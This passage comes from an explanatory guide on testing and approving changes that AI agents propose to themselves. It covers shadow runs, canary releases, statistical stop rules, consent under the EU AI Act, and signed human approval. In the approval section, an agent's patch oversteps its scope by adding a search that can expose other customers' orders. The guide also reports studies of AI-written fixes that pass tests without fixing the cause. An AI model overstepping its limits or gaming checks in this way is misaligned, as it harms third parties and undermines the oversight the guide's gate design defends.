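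A trial in San Diego was closer to the shop's comparison of two versions. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER, which two emergency departments had already used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When COMPOSER's risk score was uncertain, the language model read the patient's notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. For six weeks in 2024, the new system generated alerts that the hospital didn't show to staff.

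COMPOSER and the new system both detected 70.8% of sepsis cases on the same 754 visits. The share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER to 58.2% with the new system. At the reported rates, a 20-bed unit would have about four false alarms a day instead of 16.

The true improvement may be smaller because of how the researchers counted false alarms. When a score was uncertain, the new system could raise an alert if severe sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses. But according to the paper, an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. False alarms where it ranked second to fifth would then not be counted.

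Two physicians on the study team also reviewed 50 false alarms, and in 31 of them both found reason to suspect a bacterial infection at the time. An alert that is wrong by the formal definition can still be useful, so somebody should read a sample of the disagreements before treating them all as errors.

### Language-model agents

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which several language-model agents searched clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy and recorded each one's severity, likely cause and certainty. On 263 old notes, the system detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that are reported, and a perfect score is 1.

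Over three months of silent use on 884 new notes, the F1 score was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These scores were lower than the earlier ones, but the size of the drop is inexact because the new scores also covered cause and certainty. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to a wider range of patients and changes in how clinicians wrote their notes. Either would be hard to discover from the old notes alone.

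None of these trials involved a system that proposed its own changes. A search found no published shadow runs of an agent's edits to itself, though companies may run them privately. *Governed Capability Evolution* includes a shadow state in its design, but research on self-modifying agents more often tests changes on stored cases. For example, *Code as Agent Harness* describes a loop that tests a revised harness on held-out tasks or replayed records.

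*HarnessX* (2026) shows one way such tests can fail. Its gate gives the agent two attempts at each task and rejects any edit that causes the agent to fail a task it had previously solved. On one benchmark, five similar edits in a row passed despite causing small problems the gate couldn't detect, and the sixth led to a 14% drop.

The same can happen on live inputs, so the shop could also run a sample of the traffic through the fixed earlier version it uses to catch small losses.

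### What a shadow run can't show

Customers never see lookup-15's answer, so the shop can't learn whether they would understand it, trust it or notice a mistake in it. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes the same limit in medicine. A silent evaluation can measure missing data, delay and the number of alerts, but finding out whether clinicians' decisions improve requires a later study in which they see the output.

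Gallifant and colleagues ran such a study, with 17 research staff who reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. With the suggestions, staff took 2.7 minutes less per note and graded all current side effects correctly on 25.9% of notes, up from 19.4%. Their agreement with one another rose far more, an effect the silent trial couldn't have revealed. On one set of notes, it went from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from better judgment and how much from people accepting the same suggestions, right or wrong.

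Suppressing writes also limits what a shadow run can show. If lookup-15 tries to issue a refund, the log shows the amount and the order, but not whether the bank would have declined the payment. The candidate may then check the order, see no refund and try again, which would look like a fault in the patch. The shop can keep the candidate's later steps consistent by storing its changes in a temporary copy that only the candidate reads, but this doesn't show how the bank or the customer would respond.

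As in replay, the comparison weakens once the two versions give different answers, because the customer's next message responds to lookup-14's answer. The shop can reset lookup-15 after every turn so it always continues the conversation the customer actually had. That gives a fair comparison of single replies, but it never tests a whole conversation in which lookup-15 writes every reply.

Simulated customers can fill part of this gap. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes customer-service agents that deal with simulated customers before a live test. In the test, the share of requests resolved without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher for an agent developed this way than for another agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of simulation, though. A simulated customer's reactions also depend on its designers' assumptions or its language model, so finding out how real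 customers react requires a canary.

### The cost and the copied data

A shadow run roughly doubles the cost of running the model on the requests it copies, and adding a second incumbent triples it. The shop can reduce the cost by copying only some of its traffic. Since the patch changes nothing until the agent calls the lookup tool, the shop can also skip conversations in which the agent never calls it.

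People's time may well cost more than computing. Gallifant and colleagues paid US$18.50 to run the language model on 884 notes, or about 2 cents per note, but each note had 36 labels to compare with human review.

Copying live inputs also means a second system handles customers' personal data, usually without their knowledge. Ethics boards waived consent for the silent trials run by Shashikumar and colleagues and by Gallifant and colleagues. In the second case, they did so because they considered the risk minimal and the research didn't change anyone's care. An online shop usually has no such board, so someone outside the team that wants the patch should decide whether the copying is acceptable.

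Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 patients and families, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. This offers only limited guidance on shadow runs, because people who support a tool that helps their doctor may not agree to let an untested one read their records in the background.

A common precaution is to use only data from people who have allowed it and to remove names and other identifying details. Williams and colleagues did both for their ChatGPT replays, and also excluded business customers and temporary chats. They note that their results best represent the conversations that remained. The shop would have the same problem if the customers who opted out asked different kinds of questions.

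Removing personal details would also make part of the test impossible, because the e-mail fallback can't run without a real e-mail address. The shop therefore has to protect the data in other ways, such as running lookup-15 on the same systems as lookup-14, limiting access to the logs and deleting them on a fixed date. Shashikumar and colleagues kept patients' notes within the hospital's own cloud environment by using an open model. Gallifant and colleagues used a commercial model through a connection that met US health-privacy rules, because the open models they tried performed worse.

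Before the shadow run starts, the shop also needs to decide whether the fallback may search by e-mail address. Customers won't see the results, but the search will already use their data in a new way.

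## Canaries and the consent of those exposed

The shadow run shows the shop how lookup-15's answers compare with lookup-14's, without sending any of lookup-15's answers to customers. In a canary, some customers receive them. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, with an evaluation that helps decide whether to continue. Users who stay on the old version form the control group.

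A canary limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the fault affects 1% of all requests. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud, which sells hosting for such systems.

### Who takes part, and for how long

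The shop could send a random 5% of customers to lookup-15 without telling them. If it asks for consent instead, it should then divide the volunteers at random between lookup-14 and lookup-15. Volunteers may be more patient or more used to technology than other customers, so comparing volunteers on lookup-15 with everyone else on lookup-14 would mix the effect of the patch with the effect of those differences.

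Suppose the shop handles 2,000 order lookups a day and one customer in ten agrees to take part. Volunteers would make about 200 lookups a day, or 100 for each version. The comparison is fair, but the result may not hold for customers who declined. The shop can check whether the volunteers include enough people with several open orders, since the e-mail fallback is most likely to fail for those customers.

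Each customer should stay with one version throughout the canary. Google warns that a canary's response can change the client's next request, and if that request goes to the control group, the canary has altered the behaviour it is supposed to be compared with. A self-modifying agent can also affect the control group through shared memory. If lookup-15 saves notes in a memory that lookup-14 also reads, its mistakes will spread to the control group and the two versions will look more alike than they are. The shop therefore needs to give each version its own memory, and it should stop both from adopting further changes during the canary.

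As in a shadow run, both versions have to run over the same period, or the shop might compare a working day with a weekend. The period also has to be long enough, because a quiet night won't reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. Google wants the canary to last at least as long as one complete unit of work. For a customer who asks about a parcel, that unit arguably ends when the parcel arrives, because the customer may not discover until then that the agent described the wrong one. The shop should therefore keep following up after the last canary conversation.

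Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. At 12 days per canary, the shop could test about 30 patches a year. The agents in the Self-Healing Harness experiment proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, so replay and shadow runs have to eliminate most candidates before the canary stage.

### Measures and stop conditions

The shop should choose its measures and limits before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to explain away bad ones. Google suggests ranking possible measures by how well they indicate problems users would notice and keeping the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. Processor use, for example, may rise without affecting anyone. If such measures cause frequent false alarms, engineers may ignore the canary or switch it off.

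Monitoring also has to measure the two versions separately. In Google's example, the canary's error rate was 20%, but the overall rate was only 1%, which could pass for ordinary noise. The measurement period matters too. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the monitoring counts errors over the past hour, an unrelated fault from before the canary began can make the canary fail.

Google would pause and reverse the release, or call a person, if the canary's error rate moved too far from the control group's. It also recommends absolute limits, since a fault in a shared database can harm both groups equally and leave no difference between them. For the patch, the shop might set these conditions:

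| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent shows a customer somebody else's personal data | Stop at once, after a single case |
| Wrong answers exceed 10% after the first 135 cases | Stop and investigate |
| Wrong answers in either group exceed 5% over a full day | Pause the canary and check the shared systems |
| 1,140 cases in each group without an earlier stop | Compare the versions and pass the result to the approver |

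Stopping a canary early for harm is safer than stopping it early for success. A false alarm delays a good patch, but ending the canary as soon as lookup-15 is ahead would favour candidates that are ahead by luck. The shop can avoid this by using a test designed for repeated checks, such as the betting test described earlier.

### How many cases a canary needs

Suppose lookup-14 gives a wrong answer in 2% of cases, and the shop wants to know if lookup-15 raises that to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard approximation for the number of cases in each group is

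n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 1,140. Even then, the test would miss a doubling of errors one time in five.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases needed in each group | Days at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | Less than 1 |
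| 10% | 135 | 2 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 12 |
| 3% | 3,820 | 39 |

The figure for 20% is rough, because the approximation works poorly when one group has almost no errors. Still, the pattern explains why Google recommends running canaries in stages. A small first group is enough to expose crashes and other obvious faults, and a larger group can then reveal subtler ones.

The shop must expose the same number of people to reach a verdict, whatever share of traffic the canary receives. If lookup-15 doubles the error rate, the 1,140 cases will include about 23 extra wrong answers whether the canary takes three days or twelve. A smaller share gives the shop more time to notice a severe fault before many customers encounter it.

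Rare, serious faults are harder. If the first 600 canary cases contain no serious error, the shop can find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with that result by solving

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.005. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.5%, or one customer in 200. A fault that strikes once in 1,000 cases has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%, of appearing at all, so the canary would more likely than not miss it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 cases, or 30 days.

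If a fault shows somebody else's address once in 10,000 conversations, a canary of 600 cases has only a 6% chance of catching it. After promotion, at 2,000 lookups a day, the fault would occur about every five days. No canary of practical size can rule out a fault that rare, so the shop should prevent it by limiting what data the tool can reach.

These calculations assume the cases are independent. If one customer asks about the same parcel six times, the shop learns less than it would from six customers, so it will need more conversations than the formulas suggest.

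### How Kayenta compares two versions

Netflix and Google built Kayenta, an open-source tool that automates much of the comparison between a canary and its baseline, which is the old version running alongside it. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, the tool grew out of Netflix's internal system and works with the release software Spinnaker. A program that has run for weeks may behave differently from a fresh copy, so a team should start a new copy of the old version as the baseline.

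Kayenta collects repeated readings of each measure from both groups. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes how the default judge then applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every canary reading with every baseline reading. The test depends on which reading is higher, so one extreme value can't dominate it as it can an average.

Suppose the shop takes five readings of response time, in seconds:

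- Lookup-14: 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4
- Lookup-15: 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3

Lookup-15 is slower in all 25 pairs. The median of the 25 differences, known as the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, is 0.7 seconds, and an exact 98% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. The judge's tolerance band extends a quarter of the estimate on either side of zero, here ±0.175 seconds. The whole interval lies outside that band, so the difference counts as statistically significant.

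The judge then compares the size of the change with a limit the team chose. Lookup-15's average is 2.94 seconds and lookup-14's is 2.2, a ratio of 1.34. If the shop allows a ratio of 1.2, the judge labels the measure "High". The default limit is 1.0, which tolerates no significant increase. The tolerance band shrinks with the estimated difference, so it mainly filters out imprecisely measured differences, although Spinnaker describes it as a way to ignore small ones. A team that wants to ignore a tiny but precisely measured slowdown has to raise the limit.

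Because of the order of the two checks, a canary can exceed its limit and still pass. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% against a limit of 20%, but the canary passes because the readings vary too much for the rise to be statistically significant. When evidence is weak, Kayenta passes the candidate, whereas the patch acceptance tests described earlier keep the incumbent. A canary with too few cases is therefore easy to pass, so a team needs to set a minimum number of cases before it relies on the result. The significance test also assumes that readings are independent, but response times from one minute to the next often rise and fall together.

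Kayenta turns the results into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of measures that pass, with optional weights for groups of measures. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and treating lower scores, down to 75, as marginal. If one of ten equally weighted measures fails, the score is 90 and the canary is marginal. If the team adds ten measures that the patch can't affect, the same failure gives a score of 95, which passes. A team can keep extra measures from hiding a serious failure by marking a measure as critical, so that a large enough change in it sets the whole score to zero.

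Missing data can also mislead the judge. For error counts, Spinnaker suggests treating missing readings as zero, because a system with no errors may report nothing. But if lookup-15's error log breaks, the canary will appear to have no errors. The shop should pair the error count with another measure that must always have data, such as the number of conversations completed.

Kayenta can compare only the metrics the shop supplies. Servers record response times automatically, but a person or a program must check whether the agent described the right parcel before the shop can count wrong answers.

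### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its protection software, on customers' Windows computers. The update crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, but it had already reached computers online during those 78 minutes. It took about ten days for roughly 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

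According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new Falcon code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update contained detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data and released without staging.

The fault had existed since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template for a new type of rule had 21 fields, while Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. The four rules released in March and April didn't use the field either. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific value there. The program that checked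 new rules was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be available, so it passed the rule. Falcon then tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had relied on its stress test in March, the checking program and the success of the four earlier rules. The new rule used a field that no test or earlier rule had used, so none of these was evidence that the field would work. A canary would very probably have caught the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a notification of the relevant type. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary first and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and gives customers more control over when they receive the rules.

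Detection rules took the faster route because they are meant to counter new attacks quickly. But catching a fault this obvious doesn't take a 12-day canary. Amados's *The Data Canary* (2026) describes a Netflix system that tests changes to catalogue data on live traffic and detects problems in under ten minutes. According to sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), a summary of her account, Netflix built the system after corrupted data disrupted streaming. The existing canaries had missed the corruption because they ran only when code changed.

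Self-modifying agents could create the same gap. A new standing instruction or a stored memory can change an agent's behaviour as much as new code can, so a team that sends only code through its canary would leave many of its agent's changes untested. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen make a related case for canaries at their company, CloudKitchens, as programmers use AI to write more code. Over 80% of the company's service releases already go through one.

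### What participants should know

Google's chapter has no step for asking users whether they want to take part. It describes canary groups as portions of traffic, which is understandable when the change is a faster web server and the likely harm is a page that fails to load. But an agent can give a customer false information or use personal data in a new way, and a successful canary can't establish whether the shop has the right to expose that customer to the risk.

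Customers' consent means little unless they know how the version they will get is different. The shop could explain that it is testing a change its AI agent wrote, that the agent may look up orders by e-mail address and may describe the wrong one, and that the test lasts 12 days. It should also explain how to reach a person and how to leave the test. A request to "help us improve our service" would leave out almost all of this. Customers who decline should get the ordinary service without a longer wait.

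Customers should be able to leave the canary in one step, but leaving can't switch them to lookup-14 in the middle of a conversation, for the same reasons that hot-swapping is a bad idea. The shop can pass the current conversation to a human colleague and use lookup-14 from the next one. It should also count withdrawals anonymously and treat a rise as a warning. Customers who received a wrong answer are probably the most likely to leave, so if their cases are missing from the results, lookup-15 will look better than it is.

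A participant can't consent for other people. Suppose a couple share an e-mail address and one of them joins the test. When she mistypes an order number, the fallback returns the most recent order under that address, which is her partner's. She learns what he bought and where he is having it delivered, though he never agreed to the test. A gift order can expose a friend's address in the same way.

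The shop can reduce this risk by excluding shared accounts where it can recognise them and by hiding names and addresses in any order the fallback finds. If the shop still discloses someone's data, it owes that person at least an explanation and a remedy, as it would a participant. If the shop can't keep outsiders reasonably safe, more consent forms won't help, and the fallback shouldn't enter the canary.

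### The EU's rules for testing in real-world conditions

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these principles law for certain systems. It generally exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its *Recital 141* explains that real-world testing is treated differently because of the possible consequences for the people involved.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers high-risk systems tested outside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development of new systems. It originally applied to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

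The shop's support agent would normally fall outside these categories. Article 60 also concerns tests before a system goes on the market or into service, so it doesn't neatly fit a patch to an agent that already has customers. Even so, its conditions offer a useful model for a canary:

| Matter | Requirement in Article 60 |
|---|---|
| Permission | The national authority must approve the test and its plan. No answer within 30 days counts as approval where national law allows that. |
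| Duration | No longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months after notice and an explanation |
| Oversight | Qualified people with the training and authority to do the job |
| Reversibility | It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Withdrawal | At any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, with a right to have personal data deleted |
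| Serious incidents | The provider must report them and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend or end the test |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024), people must give free and informed consent before they take part in a test. The provider must tell them the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, any likely inconvenience, their right to refuse or withdraw, how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. It must document their consent and give them a copy. The provider must also register the test and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

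Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.

The consent rule covers only "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. The partner whose order appeared by accident would probably not count as a subject. But Article 60 makes the provider liable under existing law for any damage caused during the test, whether or not the victim was a participant. Data protection law also still applies to everyone.

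The published text of the EU AI Act's *Article 61* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

It also added Article 60a to the EU AI Act, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as aircraft and motor vehicles. States that do so must keep the rules on consent and withdrawal, but the article leaves out Article 60's requirement that decisions be reversible. That omission is probably unavoidable, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake, but it makes consent and the safety of bystanders more important.

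### Why people object to tests

Asking for consent can make a canary look more dangerous than promoting the patch to everyone at once, although the canary exposes far fewer people. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer and colleagues described a similar reaction to randomised experiments, based on 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often considered it inappropriate to compare two policies in an experiment, even when they thought it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone without a test. This was true even when they had no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

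Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages could produce this result even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose that, out of 100 people, ten object only to policy A and ten others object only to policy B. Each policy is acceptable to 90 people. An experiment uses both policies, so all 20 objectors have a reason to reject it, and it appears less popular than either policy.

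In a 2020 follow-up, Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues asked the same people to judge both policies and the experiment comparing them. Some approved of both policies but still objected to the experiment. The explanation from Mislavsky and colleagues can't account for those objections. So the averages may exaggerate the aversion, but some of it seems to be real.

These studies measured how people judge experiments described to them, and an objection in a survey doesn't settle what is ethical. A canary of lookup-15 differs from a comparison of two acceptable policies because the shop doesn't yet know whether the patch is acceptable. Participants in the canary bear a risk partly for the benefit of later customers, which is a good reason to ask for their consent.

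But if getting consent is so burdensome that the shop skips the canary, every customer will get the untested patch without being asked. A proportionate rule would depend on what the change can do. A clear notice and an easy way to opt out seem enough for the part of the patch that ignores spaces and hyphens, but the shop should ask customers before exposing them to the e-mail fallback. That is another reason to split the patch in two, so that the formatting fix doesn't have to wait for volunteers.

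## Approval by an authorised person

If the canary ends without triggering a stop condition, an authorised person must still decide whether to release lookup-15 to every customer. The automated stages can reject a patch, but only the approver can permit its promotion, and she is accountable for the result.

### What the approver sees

The approver should start with the difference between lookup-15 and lookup-14, which is short enough to read line by line. She also needs the results of every stage and the number of attempts the agent has made, since the same score is weaker evidence on a second attempt than on a first. Totals aren't enough, so she should be able to open each of the 14 cases that lookup-15 failed and lookup-14 had solved in the test on 400 new cases. She also needs a list of new permissions and a rollback plan that names the version to restore, who will restore it, and anything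 that restoring it can't undo.

Programs, not the agent that wrote the patch, should assemble this evidence from the logs. The agent's explanation and forecasts can still help, but they should come after the evidence and be labelled as the agent's.

### One approval for one exact version

Suppose the approver agrees on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent corrects a small mistake in the code. The new code may still be called lookup-15, but nobody has tested or approved it. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, makes such a change detectable. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, changing one character gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

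The shop can use the fingerprint in four steps:

1. The release system packs the candidate's code, prompts, tools, settings and the name of its language model into one file, always in the same order.
2. It calculates the file's fingerprint and stores it with every test result.
3. The approver signs the fingerprint with a private key that the agent can't reach, such as one on a small device that she has to touch.
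4. Just before promotion, the release system recalculates the fingerprint from the files it is about to load and checks it against the signed one. If they differ, it refuses to continue.

A matching fingerprint shows that the files are the ones the shop tested, but not that they are any good. It also can't detect changes outside the package. If the shop rents its language model, the provider could change it without changing its name, so the shop should request a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one.

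Approval should also expire, because the evidence compares lookup-15 only with lookup-14, on questions customers asked during a particular few weeks. If the shop promotes a different patch first, lookup-15 would replace a version that nobody has compared it with. The shop might let an approval lapse after 14 days, or immediately if the incumbent, the language model, the program that judges answers or the gate's rules change. It can then repeat the affected tests and ask for approval again.

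### Why the proposer can't approve

Accountants separate duties so that the employee who requests a payment can't also authorise it. This guards against both fraud and honest mistakes, which people tend to repeat when they check their own work. An agent that accepted the most recent order as a reasonable guess when it wrote the e-mail fallback will probably accept it again when it reviews the patch.

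The same rule has to cover anything that acts for the agent, including helper agents it starts and other copies of the model that take its instructions. Employees' accounts are easier to overlook, since agents often work under the login of the person who started them and the log could show a human name beside an approval that no human gave. Requiring a physical touch on a signing device prevents this. The employee who asked for the patch shouldn't be the only approver either, since that person already wants it deployed.

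Some products now let an AI system approve changes. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which must be approved before the team merges it into the main code. Smith's *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can now approve pull requests as well as review them. WAM's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship* (2026) describes a set of agents, one of which repairs pull requests while another can approve routine ones. The approving agent follows a policy that the team writes and stores with its code. The agents that propose changes must not be able to edit the policy file, so it is one of the gate's protected components. By writing the policy, a person in effect approves a whole class of changes in advance.

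A second AI system is also a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the tests miss 10% of faults and an AI reviewer, working alone, would miss 30%. Both would miss 3% of faults if their mistakes are unrelated, but this could rise to 10% if the reviewer overlooks the same faults as the agent that wrote the patch and its tests.

### The shop's approval record

The table below continues the invented example. The approver refuses lookup-15 although it has passed every automated stage. The agent then submits lookup-16, which contains only the formatting fix, and the shop tests it from the beginning on new cases.

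| Entry | Lookup-15 | Lookup-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from lookup-14 | Ignores formatting, and falls back on the latest order under the customer's e-mail address | Ignores formatting |
| Proposer | Support agent | Support agent |
| Recorded failures fixed | 36 of 38 | 31 of 38 |
| Protected cases made worse | None | None |
| 400 new cases | 30 wins, 14 losses (p = 0.011, limit 0.025) | 22 wins, 5 losses (p = 0.0008, limit 0.0083) |
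| Shadow run on 5,000 requests | The fallback changed 63 answers: 44 right orders, 19 wrong ones | No wrong orders among the changed answers |
| Canary, 1,140 cases in each group | 27 wrong answers, compared with 23 for lookup-14 | 21 wrong answers, compared with 24 for lookup-14 |
| New permissions | Search orders by e-mail address | None |
| Rollback plan | Restore lookup-14 with its settings and search index, and contact customers who got a wrong answer | The same |
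| Fingerprint (shortened) | 4be1…c09d | a72f…5e38 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |
| Reason | The fallback goes beyond the fault and can disclose other people's orders | Fixes the reported fault and needs no new data |
| Valid until | Not applicable | 14 days after signing, or any change to the incumbent, model, judge or gate rules |
| Signed by | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |

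Lookup-15 fixed more of the recorded failures, and its result on the new cases met the standard for a first attempt. The approver objects to the agent's goal of reducing how often the tool finds no match. Customers need the right order, so when the tool finds no match, asking them to check the number might serve them better than guessing.

She also has to consider whether the change exceeds its purpose. The failures came from spaces, hyphens and capital letters, and fixing them doesn't require a search by e-mail address. The shop had allowed that search only for the tests.

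The third matter is who bears the risk. At 2,000 lookups a day, the shadow results suggest that the fallback would help about 18 customers a day and give about eight information about the wrong parcel. The statistical test subtracts losses from wins, giving them equal weight. But a customer who gets no answer can ask a person, while someone whose partner sees an order meant as a surprise can't undo the disclosure. The shop would save staff time, but some of the harm would fall on people who never contacted it.

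A security patch can pass its tests without fixing the vulnerability. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading AI models of 2026 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix without changing the program's other behaviour. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose difficult vulnerabilities, so the failure rate is probably lower for ordinary patches. They recommend oversight by skilled engineers who know the code, because a reviewer who only confirms that the tests passed would miss these faults.

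### SapFix and CodeMender

Companies have required human approval for machine-written fixes since well before current agents existed. In 2018, Facebook, now Meta, tested SapFix, which wrote fixes for crashes found by the company's automated testing tool. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* says that engineers are always involved and that reviewers had accepted some of the fixes, which then went into production.

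*Automated Program Repair Deployed at Facebook*, a later summary, reports that SapFix wrote 165 patches for 57 crashes in the first three months, and that 131 of the patches passed every test. SapFix sent engineers 55 suggestions, covering 55 of the crashes, so they did not have to review the other 76 patches that passed. The median time from detecting a fault to requesting approval was 69 minutes, according to ByteByteGo.

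ByteByteGo's *Automated Bug Fixing at Facebook Scale* explains that, to review its fix, SapFix chose the engineer who had submitted the faulty change. That engineer knew the code and hadn't written the fix, but may have held the mistaken assumption that caused the crash. Facebook also notified other engineers, who could catch such a mistake.

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that fixes security flaws, followed a similar rule. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that by October 2025, after six months of work, the agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. The system first checked whether each patch fixed the root cause, worked correctly, caused no regressions and followed the project's style. Google's researchers then reviewed every patch before submitting it. The projects' maintainers also had to accept it, so the final decision lay outside the organisation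 that built the agent. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches reviewers rejected, which would help show how much the human review contributed.

Google opened a preview of CodeMender to customers in July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, *Now in preview*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), CodeMender builds an attack to confirm that a flaw is real, writes a patch, and uses another model to check for damage elsewhere. The customer's own developers now review the changes, and none enters the customer's code without manual approval.

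Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats and* (2026) reports that, by November, Google had added an option to also require a person's approval before the tool wrote local files or ran commands. This protects the customer during testing, when an agent that builds attacks can cause harm before it has proposed anything. It also gives people more requests to answer.

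### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer as in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work.

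| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If these percentages cover the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold.

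Reviewers don't seem to have been more careless with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the target was announced, pull requests that the company attributed to AI were no less likely than others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. But by the end of the study the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, so the fall in human review still mostly affected AI-written code.

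The loss of human review didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These rough measures miss incidents and gradual damage to the code, and rapid growth in new work can make the share of reversals look smaller. The automated reviews may also have caught some of the faults that people would have found. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, so results may differ at other firms.

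Anthropic has met the same limit. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code Anthropic merged into production in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated files that no person wrote.

Engineers at Anthropic direct and review much of this work, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company describes that code as its engineers' work, so the result doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes. The company says that human review has become a new bottleneck.

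Other figures suggest that many changes get no human review, though they are difficult to compare. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) makes the widely quoted claim that 31.3% more pull requests merge without review by a person or an AI system. The company used data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

The figure is a relative increase, and Faros doesn't give the starting rate. If it refers to the share of changes that went unreviewed, a rise from 10% to about 13% would fit. If it refers to the number of unreviewed changes, part of the increase would come from the growth in merged work, which rose 16.2% per developer. The comparison has no control group, so other developments over the two years could have contributed. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams and benefits when managers worry about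 such figures.

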